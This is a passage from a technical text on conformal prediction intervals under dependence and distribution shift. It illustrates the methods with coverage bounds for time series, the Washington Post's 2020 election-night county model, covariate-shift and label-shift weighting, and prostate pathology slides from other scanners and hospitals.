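The bound on the coverage gap for drifting data, which depends on how much the data's distribution changes when the new case is swapped with a past one, is of little use here. With t = 10, the last two scores in the moving-average series lie within 0.54 standard deviations of each other about 84% of the time. After a swap with a case from the distant past, the last two scores come from unrelated moments and are that close only 50% of the time. The total variation distance between the original and swapped series is therefore at least 0.33. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, the bound allows coverage to fall by more than 32 points, even though the data have not drifted.

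Moving whole blocks leaves nearly all neighbours together. The only new join is between the two pieces, and the deleted gap has already made them almost independent. The proof for a model trained on separate data uses this as follows:

1. The interval contains the outcome exactly when the new score is at most the 1−α quantile of all n+1 scores.
2. Delete τ scores from the list. This moves the quantile only slightly, because τ scores are a small share of the list.
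3. Rearrange the pieces so that score k comes last instead of the new score. The probability that the last score is below the quantile changes by at most Ψₖ(τ).
4. Put the deleted scores back. Over both steps, deletion and restoration cost at most τ/(n+1) in the level of the quantile.
5. Average over all k. In any list, at least a share 1−α−τ/(n+1) of the scores lie at or below the quantile of that level.

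The result holds for every τ, so the best choice counts:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − min over τ of {τ/(n+1) + Ψ̄(τ)}.

For the moving average with t = 10 and n = 1,000, choosing τ = 10 makes the second term zero, so the coverage loss is at most 10/1,001, or about 1 percentage point. The blocks exist only in the proof, so the user doesn't delete or move any data. If no scores tie, a matching result limits overcoverage to at most the same sum, apart from rounding.

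Oliveira and colleagues earlier proved a bound of order √(τ/n), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, it gives √(10/1,000), or 10 points, for the same series. Reaching 1 point would take 100,000 calibration cases. Their proof requires the threshold to be accurate for nearly every calibration set, and the error of a single threshold shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Marginal coverage averages over calibration sets, so thresholds that are too high offset most of the coverage lost to those that are too low. The slower rate still matters to someone who will use a single calibration set for a year.

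Barber and Pananjady also show that no bound based on β(τ) alone can be much smaller than theirs. In their example, the scores are usually independent, but with a small probability they rise steadily from first to last. When that happens, the newest score is almost always the largest and the interval misses it. At a 90% target, the loss of coverage is at least 22% of the maximum the mixing bound allows.

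The bound on coverage loss can still be far too pessimistic for ordinary series. *Doubly Robust Adaptive Conformal Inference for Causal Effects Under Temporal Dependence* (2026) evaluates it for a first-order autoregression with 2,000 time points. The bound allows coverage to fall by 3.3 percentage points at a coefficient of 0.90, 6.2 at 0.95 and 23 at 0.99, but coverage hardly changed in the paper's simulations.

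*Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) gives an example where the bound gives no guarantee. Each value is half the previous one plus the result of a coin toss, 0 or 1. The binary digits of each value record every past toss, so today's value can be recovered exactly from one far in the future. The mixing and switch coefficients therefore equal 1 at every gap. But coverage in a regression with noise built from this series stayed within 1 percentage point of 90%, with calibration sets of 128 to 4,096 cases. The paper's theory instead measures how much a later value changes if one toss comes out differently, and that effect halves at every step.

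### Temperatures and market prices

Oliveira and colleagues tested split conformal prediction on temperatures at 7,512 places worldwide. They predicted the average temperature over the next 14 days using the average for the same date over the previous 30 years. For each date from 2009 to 2022, they set one threshold from the errors on that date in earlier years, pooled across all places. Neighbouring places have similar weather, so the cases depend on one another in both space and time. Average coverage was 90.9% against a target of 90%, with intervals 9.6°C wide. Weighting the errors by closeness in time and space brought coverage to 90.0% and made the intervals at most 3% narrower.

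They also predicted the euro-dollar exchange rate, the price of Brent crude oil and the S&P 500 index minute by minute throughout 2021. Each prediction used the latest 1,500 minutes, 1,000 for training and 500 for calibration. Coverage over the year was above 89.5% for all three series. Because the window moved forward every minute, this result doesn't show that a threshold set in January would have stayed valid until December.

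### What the average hides

Good average coverage can hide poor coverage in a minority of cases, and in a time series those cases often come one after another. Suppose intervals with a fixed threshold cover 97% of outcomes in a market's calm periods, which make up 80% of the time, and 62% in its turbulent periods. Average coverage is 90%, but 76% of all misses fall in the turbulent periods. In a turbulent spell of 50 days, the user should expect 19 misses rather than the five expected at 90% coverage.

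Misses come in runs even when the spread of the errors never changes. In the moving-average series with t = 10, after a miss, an interval with exactly 90% coverage also misses the next outcome about 65% of the time. A grid operator with enough reserve power for one bad hour in ten may not have enough for six in a row. Correcting the threshold after each outcome, instead of keeping it fixed, can shorten these runs.

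In the temperature study, coverage also varied from place to place, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, because a single threshold served the whole globe. Calibrating separately for turbulent periods helps if the user can recognise them before the outcome arrives. Oliveira and colleagues calibrated on minutes that followed high volatility and tested on other such minutes. Coverage was between 87.1% and 88.9% when they selected the calibration minutes from a window of 500, and between 89.3% and 89.9% with a window of 5,000.

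Runs of misses also make coverage harder to audit, because a year of hourly outcomes contains far less information than 8,760 independent cases. In *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) set a threshold for New England's electricity demand using 2024 data and applied it throughout 2025. The resulting intervals covered 91.2% of the hours. If the errors were exchangeable, 95% of such results would lie between 89.1% and 90.9%, so an auditor who assumed exchangeability would conclude that the intervals were too wide. The researchers also estimated this range from the data by calibrating on one block of 424 hours, testing on the next, and repeating this across the calibration year. Scaled to a full year, the range was 84.4% to 93.5%, so even 85% coverage over a year would not be good evidence of drift.

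### Models that use recent outcomes

Most forecasting models take recent outcomes as inputs. This can help coverage, because a model that captures the dependence between outcomes leaves nearly independent errors, and the threshold is calculated only from those errors. The models in the autoregression experiment used the latest 11 values, which probably contributed to their good coverage.

It also complicates the theory. If a model uses the previous L cases, each score depends on L+1 cases and overlaps with its neighbours. The scores can then be dependent even when the data are exchangeable, so the classical guarantee no longer applies. Barber and Pananjady's bound for a stationary series becomes

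(τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ),

again with the best τ. For t = 10, L = 10 and n = 1,000, the possible loss rises from 1 point to 2. Training the model on the stretch just before the calibration set adds another difficulty, because the first calibration cases resemble the training data more than the new case does. The proof handles this by ignoring the first few calibration scores. Ignoring ten of them raises the possible loss in the example only to 2.1 points.

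Methods that avoid splitting the data are less robust. The jackknife, or leave-one-out method, computes each case's error with a model trained on all the other cases. Jiang, Barber and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Leave a Window Out* on a moving average of order 1 with 200 cases, predicting each value from its two most similar predecessors or successors in the training data. When the values had many dimensions, the jackknife's coverage fell well below the 90% target, while split conformal prediction stayed close to it. The jackknife's errors are too small because the model can use the case just after the one left out, which would not be available in a real forecast. Leaving out a window of later cases as well restored coverage and gave smaller prediction regions than the split method.

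Other methods adapt the procedure to time series but require different assumptions. Block conformal prediction, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues proposed in 2018, rearranges whole blocks of the series instead of single cases. It assumes that the blocks are approximately exchangeable, and the user must choose blocks long enough to contain most of the dependence but short enough to leave enough blocks to compare.

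EnbPI, an ensemble method by Chen Xu and Yao Xie, trains many models on resampled data and calculates the error for each case using only models that did not train on it. It needs no separate calibration set, but its guarantee assumes that the predictions converge to the truth as data accumulate and that dependence among the errors fades. Oliveira and colleagues compared EnbPI with split conformal prediction on a simulated random walk around a ring. EnbPI covered 86.6% of the outcomes and the split method covered 91.4%, though EnbPI's intervals were less than half as wide.

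### The need for stationarity

Dependence does little harm in these results because the new score still has the same distribution as the calibration scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* therefore identifies non-stationarity as the main problem for conformal forecasts. Oliveira and colleagues extend their bound to non-stationary series by also subtracting the total variation distance between the distribution of the new case and that of a randomly chosen calibration case. More data reduces the loss from dependence but not this distance, which may increase if the extra cases are older.

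A stationary series can have turbulent spells if they recur at a steady rate, and a long enough calibration set then contains them in the right proportion. The Australian electricity data had one long noisy stretch in two and a half years. It could have been one of many in a stationary series or the result of a change that would never recur, and nobody can tell which from a record that contains only one.

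## Election night 2020 and counties that do not report at random

Cases can arrive in a misleading order even when nothing changes over time. When a US county reports on election night, its residents have finished voting, and officials are only releasing the totals. Both the reporting order and the way people vote depend on time zone, county size and state law, so the counties that have reported are not exchangeable with the rest. If counties reported in random order, they would be exchangeable, and conformal prediction would work as it does on shuffled data.

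### The Washington Post's live model

During the 2020 presidential election, The Washington Post ran a model that used results from counties that had finished counting to estimate the outstanding votes elsewhere. Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020) quotes the Post's director of engineering, who said the tool was "not designed to call races or predict outcomes". It was meant to show readers how far a partial count might be from the final one.

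The Washington Post's published code, *2020-election-night-model* (2020), uses quantile regression for the central prediction and conformal prediction for the intervals. The model worked with changes since 2016 instead of raw votes. It applied conformalized quantile regression to the finished counties to estimate a range of likely changes for a county with given demographics, then applied that range to an unfinished county's 2016 result to get a range for its final vote.

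The conformal step needs a representative sample, which the early counties do not provide. According to Stanford University's *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models*, the model's developers, Lenny Bronner and John Cherian, therefore assumed that if a finished county's vote had changed since 2016, similar counties would show the same change. Working with changes removes many differences between early and late counties, since a city that always votes heavily Democratic is not unusual if its vote changed by a typical amount. Bronner and Cherian checked the method on every presidential election from 1992 and found that its predictions closely matched the results.

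Intervals for state totals require a further assumption about how county errors are correlated, because intervals that hold for 90% of counties don't determine this. Take 100 equally large counties, each with an error of standard deviation 5 points. The statewide error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points if the county errors are independent, but 2.5 points if every pair has a correlation of 0.25. The Post's early model assumed normal errors with the same correlation between any two counties.

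On election night, Biden's range extended much further above the most likely outcome than below it. Suburban counties that had finished counting showed that he could do much better in the suburbs than Democrats had in 2016 and was unlikely to do worse. For several days, as counting continued, the model showed Biden as the likely winner in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and he won all three.

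### Which votes came first

Curiel, Stewart and Williams (2021), in *One Shift, Two Shifts, Red Shift, Blue Shift*, reconstructed the order of the 2020 count by repeatedly collecting county results from the New York Times website. An hour after the polls closed, the counties Biden won had reported 37.6% of their votes, and the counties Trump won had reported 28.7%. By the third hour, Trump's counties had reported a larger share than Biden's, 70.4% to 60.6%, and it took about two weeks for the two shares to become equal.

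The running total first overstated Biden's share and later understated it. After one hour he had 56.8% of the two-party vote, 4.5 points above his final share of 52.3%, but after six hours he was 0.9 points below it. A fixed correction that assumed early-reported votes lean Republican would have made the first hour's estimate worse.

State rules explain part of the order in which votes were reported. In states that barred officials from processing mail ballots ahead of time, the share of votes reported after four hours was about 18 percentage points lower, after adjusting for mail-ballot volume and return deadlines. Counties also reported the two candidates' votes at different rates. Among counties reporting in the first hour, the average county had counted 61.6% of Biden's eventual votes and 55.5% of Trump's. A county's partial count is therefore a biased sample of its full vote, which is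 a good reason to learn only from counties that have finished counting.

### Eastern counties as a stand-in for early ones

Barber and colleagues simulated a simpler version of this problem by treating the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone as already counted and predicting the other 1,957. They predicted each county's relative change in Democratic votes between 2016 and 2020 from its residents' ethnicity, age, sex, income and education. They used full conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target, as they had for the Australian electricity data.

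In place of weights that decay with time, they used demographic similarity. When predicting a new county, they gave each Eastern county i the weight

wᵢ = exp(−γ · distance between the two counties' 2016 demographics),

with γ set to leave an effective sample size of 100. The weights use only data from 2016, so they count as fixed, and the bound on the coverage gap from the electricity case applies.

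| Method | Coverage, least squares | Coverage, quantile regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.3% | 78.2% |
| Weighted scores | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| Weighted scores and weighted regression | 84.0% | 83.5% |

Ordinary intervals with least squares missed about 503 counties, where 90% coverage would have meant 196. The best weighted version still missed about 313.

Several things could explain why coverage stayed at least six points below the target. Weights that leave an effective sample size of 100 must draw on a fairly broad group of counties, so a western county with few close matches in the East is also compared with less similar ones. The demographic variables also omit much that could move votes, such as a state's voting rules, the local campaign or the local economy. Chance may have contributed too. If counties were independent, measured coverage would have a standard deviation of only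 0.7 points, but votes in neighbouring counties shift together and there was only one 2020 election. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also tests geography more than the order of a real count, since the Eastern zone includes New York and Atlanta as well as small rural counties.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, ordered about 3,000 counties by time zone, from Eastern to Hawaiian, and shuffled them within each zone. They predicted Biden's vote in one county after another and tracked coverage over the most recent 300. With a fixed 90% level, coverage dropped sharply when the time zone changed. It stayed close to 90% when they adjusted the level after each result. The COVID-19 forecasts below are a fuller test of this method.

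### Covariate shift and the likelihood ratio

Part of the problem has an exact solution. Suppose a threshold covers 95% of small counties and 70% of large ones. If 80% of the finished counties are small, their average coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If only 40% of the unfinished counties are small, their average coverage is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. This is a covariate shift because the two groups have different mixes of county sizes but the same relation between a county's size and its change in votes.

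The correction weights each finished county by its size group's share of the unfinished counties divided by that group's share of the finished ones. Small counties get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and large ones 0.6/0.2 = 3. Of 100 finished counties, the 80 small ones then have a total weight of 40 and the 20 large ones a total weight of 60, which matches the mix of unfinished counties.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a guarantee. Let p(x) be the density of the inputs among the calibration cases and p̃(x) their density among the new cases. The *likelihood ratio* is w(x) = p̃(x)/p(x), and for a new case with input x, calibration case i has normalized weight

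w̃ᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

These weights set the threshold in the same way as the fixed weights did for the electricity data, with the new case's own score again counting as infinite. If the ratio is known and the relation between input and outcome is the same in both groups, coverage is at least 1−α. The proof resembles the rank argument for exchangeable data:

1. Imagine seeing all n+1 cases without knowing which one is new.
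2. If case i is the new one, the joint density is p̃(xᵢ) times p(xⱼ) for every other case j, times the density of each outcome given its input.
3. This equals w(xᵢ) times a product that is the same whichever case is new. *The outcome densities cancel because both groups share the same relation between input and outcome.*
4. The probability that case i is the new one is therefore proportional to w(xᵢ), instead of being 1/(n+1).
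5. The new score is then at or below the weighted 1−α quantile of all the scores with probability at least 1−α.

In the county example, if the errors in each group are normally distributed around zero, the weighted threshold is about 35% higher than the unweighted one. It covers 99% of small counties and 84% of large ones, so weighting restores average coverage to 90% without bringing each group to that level.

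Weighting also makes the threshold noisier. The 100 finished counties have an effective sample size of 100²/(80 × 0.5² + 20 × 3²) = 50, and even this understates the noise. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) derives the large-sample distribution of the true coverage that one calibration set gives. Its variance is the average over new cases of w(x)(C − 0.9)², divided by n, where C is 1 for a covered case and 0 for a miss. In the example, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for an effective sample size of 50 and 3 for 100 unweighted counties without a shift. It exceeds 4.2 because most misses occur in large counties, which also have the large weights.

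Early in the night, the weighted method may not give a usable interval. Suppose eight small counties, each with weight 0.5, and two large counties, each with weight 3, have finished. A new large county then has 3/13, or 23%, of the total weight. The finished counties have the other 77%, which is less than the 90% required, so the interval is infinite. A new small county has 0.5/10.5, or 5%, of the total weight, so its interval is finite.

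### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise that airfoils (wing sections) made in NASA experiments. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest. To create a shift, they drew a second test set from the first with probabilities proportional to exp(x₅ − x₁), which is therefore the likelihood ratio, up to a constant that cancels. Here x₁ is the log of the sound's frequency and x₅ is the log of a thickness measured at the airfoil's surface.

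| Test set and weights | Average coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|
| No shift, no weights | 90.2% |
| Shift, no weights | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

With true weights, coverage varied more from trial to trial than it did without a shift. For ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data, coverage varied just as much when the calibration set was cut to the same effective sample size.

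To estimate the weights, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the calibration inputs from the new ones. If it gives input x a probability p of being new, the odds p/(1−p) are proportional to the likelihood ratio. Training it requires inputs from the new cases but not their outcomes, and a county's demographics are available long before its votes. Logistic regression and random forests gave the same average coverage. The forests sometimes assigned a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers kept the probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. Estimation is harder for inputs such as text, which is a problem for the language models discussed later.

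*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) proves that errors in the weights lower guaranteed coverage by at most the total variation distance between the true distribution of new cases and the one the weights imply. Suppose an analyst expects 60% of the unfinished counties to be small when the true figure is 40%. The distance is 0.2, so the guarantee drops from 90% to 70%. Under the same normally distributed errors as before, actual coverage would be about 86%.

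Weighting cannot make up for missing calibration data. *KMM-CP* (2026) points out that the theorem requires every kind of input found among the new cases to be possible among the calibration cases. In the split between Eastern and other counties, including location among the inputs violates this requirement, because no finished county resembles an unfinished one and the ratio is infinite. Leaving location out restores the overlap, but only by assuming that location makes no difference once demographics are known.

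### Whether similar counties move alike

The central assumption of the Post's model is that counties with the same recorded features have the same distribution of vote changes whether they report early or late. The assumption can still hold when reporting time depends on those features. For example, large counties can report later than small ones, as long as the model includes size as an input.

Non-random reporting becomes harmful when the vote itself delays the count. If two counties have identical demographics but one has an unexpected surge in turnout, that county has more ballots to process and may well finish later. The finished counties would then understate the surge. Mail voting could have had a similar effect in 2020, because mail ballots take more steps to count. Curiel and colleagues report that the parties had used mail ballots at fairly similar rates in recent presidential elections,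 but that Democrats used them far more in 2020.

Suppose the unweighted intervals in the county example are the prediction plus or minus 10 percentage points, which makes the weighted ones plus or minus 13.5. Suppose also that the Democratic vote grew by 5 points more in every late county than in early counties of the same size. Coverage then falls from 90% to 85%, and with a difference of 10 points it falls to 68%. The weights don't adjust for this difference because they depend only on the inputs. In the proof, the outcome densities no longer cancel, and the correct weight would include a factor that depends on the unseen votes. The difference also pushes the errors in the same direction, so they don't average out in a state total.

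*Predicting Elections using Live Data at The Washington Post* (Bronner, Johri and Bowers, 2019) describes a forerunner of the 2020 model that predicted turnout in Virginia's 2019 legislative elections with normal-theory intervals instead of conformal ones. The target coverage was 95%, but with three-quarters of precincts reporting, actual coverage was 86% for the House of Delegates and 81% for the state Senate. It recovered to 95% and 91% near the end of the count. Bronner and colleagues suspect that turnout was unusually high in the urban precincts that reported late, but they also say their formula may have narrowed the intervals too quickly as results came in.

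Analysts can use past elections to test part of the premise. The Washington Post's *elex-live-model*, the code for later elections, can take the places that have reported so far, feed the model their results from an earlier election, and calculate the error it would have made then. A large error suggests that the reporting places are unrepresentative. But a small error is little evidence against a difference that is new in the current election, such as the partisan gap in mail voting in 2020. Pournaderi derives a more direct test of the covariate-shift assumption that compares two samples. Any such test needs outcomes from some late counties, and by the time enough of them have finished, the forecast is much less useful. Trussler (2023), in teaching material for the team that calls races at NBC, advises analysts to know their model's assumptions and "why they are almost certainly wrong".

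### Later election models

By 2024 the Post's modellers had concluded that their earlier model was unstable and that the distribution of its errors changed from one election to the next. Cherian, Bronner and Candès describe the replacement in *Election modeling in 2024*. It predicts each county's margin and its turnout relative to the previous election, using ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks the coefficients so they are less sensitive to noise. They chose ridge regression partly because the model matters most when only about 250 counties have finished, and early data contain errors.

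A second rule uses counties that have nearly finished reporting. It adjusts the current margin by the amount that margins in the same state typically move as the last votes come in, to account for the late shifts that state voting rules produce. The final prediction averages the two rules, giving more weight to the one with the smaller error variance.

The intervals now combine conformal prediction with the bootstrap. The conformal step estimates the whole distribution of errors within groups of counties that have historically differed in spread. The bootstrap then refits the model to resampled data many times and draws new errors for the unfinished counties, which gives an interval directly for a state's margin. Cherian and colleagues assume that if they could fit the model to all of the night's results, the remaining errors would be independent between counties, though not identically distributed.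 A regional swing that the inputs don't capture would violate this assumption, and so would late counties whose errors differ from those of finished counties in the same group.

*Election Night 2026* (Morris, 2026) took a more cautious approach to the November 2026 midterms. Its model started from 40,000 simulated outcomes and gave more weight to those that agreed with incoming results. The county component compared results in finished counties with their last presidential vote, and gained influence as more counties finished. It made no projections from running totals, because the remaining votes often lean differently from those counted first. If a county reported a large batch of centrally counted ballots late, races with many of those ballots relied on the reweighted simulations until the batch arrived.

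## Pathology slides from another hospital

A pathologist diagnoses prostate cancer by examining thin, stained slices of tissue. Software can also examine the slides once a laboratory has scanned them. The election models relied on similar counties voting alike, but here the model's input can change between hospitals even when the tissue is the same. The tissue can look different when another laboratory stains it, and even the same slide can look different when another scanner digitises it. The next hospital's patients may also have cancer more often.

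### Prediction sets for prostate biopsies

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022), Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues added conformal prediction to an AI system that detects and grades cancer in prostate biopsies. The data came from a screening trial of men aged 50 to 69 in Stockholm. The researchers trained the system on 6,951 biopsies from 1,069 men and calibrated it on 837 biopsies from another 123 men. One laboratory prepared all the slides, and Aperio and Hamamatsu scanners digitised them.

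The system estimates the probability that a biopsy contains cancer. Conformal prediction turns this into a set that may contain "benign", "cancer", both labels or neither. The researchers counted a set with one label as a diagnosis and treated all other sets as unreliable and in need of a pathologist's judgement. They set a target of 99.9% and calibrated benign and cancerous biopsies separately.

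| | Same laboratory and scanners | Rare kinds of tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 794 | 179 |
| Errors without prediction sets | 14 (2%) | 44 (25%) |
| Errors with prediction sets | 1 (0.1%) | 3 (2%) |
| Returned as unreliable | 175 (22%) | 143 (80%) |

The rare tissue included benign growths that resemble cancer and unusual cancers that resemble benign tissue. Prediction sets prevented most errors on this tissue, but a pathologist would have had to examine four biopsies in five. The three remaining errors were also more than the 99.9% coverage target allows. At that coverage, the expected number among 179 biopsies is 0.18, and if the biopsies were independent, three or more errors would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. None of the 179 sets was empty, although the researchers describe an empty set as the typical sign of a case unlike the training data. With only two labels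 and such a high target, a set nearly always contains at least one label.

The calibration set, with 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer, was also too small to guarantee 99.9%. As the paper describes the calculation, the system rules out "cancer" only if that label fits the new biopsy worse than it fits any of the 366 calibration cancers. By the rank argument, this happens to a new cancer with probability 1/367, or 0.27%. The data therefore support a guarantee of about 99.7% for cancers and 99.8% for benign biopsies. A 99.9% guarantee needs 999 calibration cases in each class. In the first test, the system's only error was missing one of 354 cancers, or 0.28%.

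Grading the cancers was harder, and the system's most probable grade differed from the pathologist's in 33% of cases. Prediction sets with an 80% coverage target missed the pathologist's grade in 18% of cases, and 43% of the sets contained more than one grade. Pathologists also disagree with each other about grades. When 23 of them graded another 87 biopsies, the 80% sets contained 83% of their individual grades.

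In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) object to treating single-label sets as reliable diagnoses, and cite Olsson and colleagues' study as an example of this practice. Coverage is an average over sets of all sizes. A method reaches 90% coverage if 80% of cases get one correct label, 10% get both labels and 10% get one wrong label. It also reaches 90% coverage if 90% of cases get both labels and 10% get one wrong label, in which case every single-label diagnosis is wrong.

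The objection is weaker at a target of 99.9%. If that coverage holds and 78% of biopsies get a single label, at most about 0.13% of those labels can be wrong. The objection matters more when single labels are scarce. On the rare tissue, the system gave 36 single labels, and three of them (8%) were wrong.

### The same slides on another scanner

Both scanners had digitised the same 449 slides. The researchers trained a version of the system on Aperio images only. On the Aperio images of these slides, a statistical test showed no significant departure from valid coverage. On the Hamamatsu images, the error rate exceeded the tolerated rate at every target level. The tissue, staining, patients and pathologist's diagnoses were identical, so the scanner caused the failure.

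Coverage also failed on 330 slides from Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm and 1,220 from Stavanger University Hospital in Norway. These tests can't isolate one cause, because the laboratory, scanner and patients all differed. At Stavanger, different pathologists also made the reference diagnoses.

Olsson and colleagues think such failures can be useful in practice because a hospital can check for them before it relies on the system. Their test needed 49 slides to detect the new scanner and 10 to 12 to detect each outside laboratory. The supply-chain case below covers this kind of test.

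### Coverage at outside hospitals

Mehrtens and colleagues divided slides from CAMELYON17, a public collection of tumour slides from five hospitals, into small image patches. They trained networks on three of the hospitals, where the networks classified 97.6% of patches correctly. Prediction sets reached their target coverage on new patches from those hospitals but fell short at the other two. Recalibrating on 1,000 patches from the new hospitals restored coverage. However, the collection has only 50 annotated slides, so those patches represent few patients, and the result is weak evidence of coverage for the next patient at the same hospital.

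The loss of coverage also depends on the model. In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026), split conformal sets for one held-out CAMELYON17 hospital covered 94.5%, 89.2% and 81.2% of cases with three different models. The sets contained an average of 1.6 to 1.8 of the two possible labels, so even the good coverage came mostly from sets that included both "benign" and "cancer".

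In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) used models to grade diabetic eye damage from photographs of the retina. They trained and calibrated the models on images from one Indian eye hospital and tested them on images from another Indian clinic, aiming for 90% coverage. For one model, coverage fell from 90.5% to 65.7%. Only 30.2% of the prediction sets for severe disease contained the right grade, and severe disease was more common at the new clinic, at 18% of images compared with 5% in the training data.

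The new mix of grades can't account for the whole drop, assuming the internal test images had the same mix as the training images. In the worst case, the model missed every severe case in the internal test, and all its other misses were in the most advanced grade, which was also more common at the new clinic. The change of mix alone would then have lowered coverage to about 74%. The drop of at least eight more points must come from changes within grades, such as those caused by a different camera, or from chance.

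Restricting the sets to adjacent grades raised coverage of severe disease to 71%, because a set that includes moderate and advanced disease must also include the severe grade between them. The average set grew from 1.4 to 1.9 grades.

Moving a model to another hospital doesn't always reduce coverage. Hong (2026), in *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds*, used slides to predict a survival time that a cancer patient should exceed with 90% probability. Bounds calibrated on one collection of patients had estimated coverage of 96% to 101% for three cancers in another collection. These estimates rely on a correction for patients whose follow-up ended before they died, and they are imprecise, since true coverage can't exceed 100%. Some of the bounds were also easy to satisfy, with a median of just 54 days for lung cancer.

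### When cancer becomes more common

Suppose a system's prediction sets contain the right label for 92% of benign slides and 72% of slides with cancer. If 10% of slides show cancer, overall coverage is

0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%.

The system then moves to a referral hospital where 30% of slides show cancer. If benign slides and cancers there look just as they did before, coverage is

0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 72% = 86%.

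This is label shift. As with the steels and the counties, coverage falls because the new mix contains more of the cases the model handles badly. Each 10-percentage-point rise in prevalence lowers coverage by another 2 points.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, analyse two ways to correct for label shift. One is class-wise calibration, which computes one threshold from the scores of benign calibration slides and another from the scores of those with cancer. For a new slide, the method compares the score for "cancer" with the cancer threshold and the score for "benign" with the benign threshold to determine which labels belong in the prediction set, so it doesn't require the slide's true label.

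If the new slide shows cancer, its score is exchangeable with the scores of the cancer slides in the calibration set, because label shift leaves the appearance of cancers unchanged. The prediction set therefore contains "cancer" with probability at least 90%. The same holds for benign slides, so coverage is at least 90% at any prevalence. In the example, the cancer threshold must rise enough to increase coverage from 72% to 90%. More benign slides will then get both labels, because "cancer" is harder to rule out.

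Each class needs enough calibration cases of its own. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) uses an experiment with nine types of colon tissue to show how widely coverage varies from one calibration set to another when each has 10 or 50 images. With independent cases and a 90% target, about one in nine calibration sets of 50 gives a true coverage below 85%. Olsson and colleagues had 24 calibration biopsies with the highest cancer grade. At their 80% target, coverage from a group this small has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, even if the biopsies are independent.

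The other repair keeps all calibration slides together but weights them by the change in prevalence. A benign slide gets a weight of 0.7/0.9 = 0.78, and a cancer slide gets 0.3/0.1 = 3. These weights work like the covariate-shift weights for counties, except that they depend on the label. Since the new slide's label is unknown, the method tries each candidate label and gives the new slide that label's weight.

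As with the counties, reweighting restores 90% overall but not within each class. It also requires an estimate of the new prevalence, which a hospital can get from unlabelled slides. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of cancers and 5% of benign slides, and it flags 30.5% of the slides at the new hospital. The prevalence π then solves

0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.305,

which gives π = 0.30. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that coverage with estimated weights reaches the target in the limit, as the samples used for the estimate grow. Class-wise calibration has an exact guarantee for any sample size. In their test on wine-quality data, sets with the true weights were close to the target and those with estimated weights slightly below it.

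### Why a new scanner is harder to correct for

Both repairs assume that slides with the same diagnosis have the same distribution of model scores at both hospitals. A new scanner can violate this assumption. If it makes benign tissue look darker, benign slides may get higher cancer probabilities than any benign slide in the calibration set, and the old benign threshold would then be too low for them.

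The prevalence estimate also fails. Suppose 10% of slides at the new hospital show cancer, as before, but the new scanner makes the classifier flag 15% of benign slides instead of 5%, while it still flags 90% of cancers. The classifier then flags 22.5% of all slides, and the equation above gives a prevalence of 21%. The hospital would give cancers about twice their proper weight, even though prevalence hasn't changed.

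The prostate study already used class-wise calibration, and it still failed on the new scanner. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) tested class-wise sets on skin lesions in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*. The sets became less informative when the system moved from dermatoscope images, taken with a magnifying instrument for examining skin, to smartphone photographs. The classifier's macro-F1, an accuracy score that counts every class equally, fell from 74% to 55%.

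Class-wise calibration can fail even with the same scanner if the classes are too broad. In the prostate study, the cancer class includes five grades. If a new hospital sees more of the grades on which the model performs badly, the distribution of scores within the cancer class changes, even though slides of each grade look the same as before. Calibrating by grade would correct this, but it would leave very few cases for setting each threshold.

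Setting the threshold with labelled slides from the new scanner avoids these problems, because those slides come from the same distribution as the local patients' slides. With only 99 independent slides, true coverage would still vary by several percentage points from one calibration set to another, as it did for the steels. A hospital must label new slides and recalibrate after every equipment change that affects the images.

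### Patients and hospitals as the units

Biopsies from one man resemble each other, so 837 biopsies from 123 men, an average of 6.8 per man, contain less information than 837 biopsies from different men. If the misses on two biopsies from the same man have a correlation of 0.3, the set is about as informative as 305 independent biopsies.

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, point out that several observations per patient break exchangeability. One remedy is to calibrate on one randomly chosen slide per patient, which makes the calibration cases exchangeable but discards most of the data. Hong instead combines all of a patient's slides into one input and makes one prediction per patient. Each patient's slides also have to stay on the same side of every split, as with the turbofan engines.

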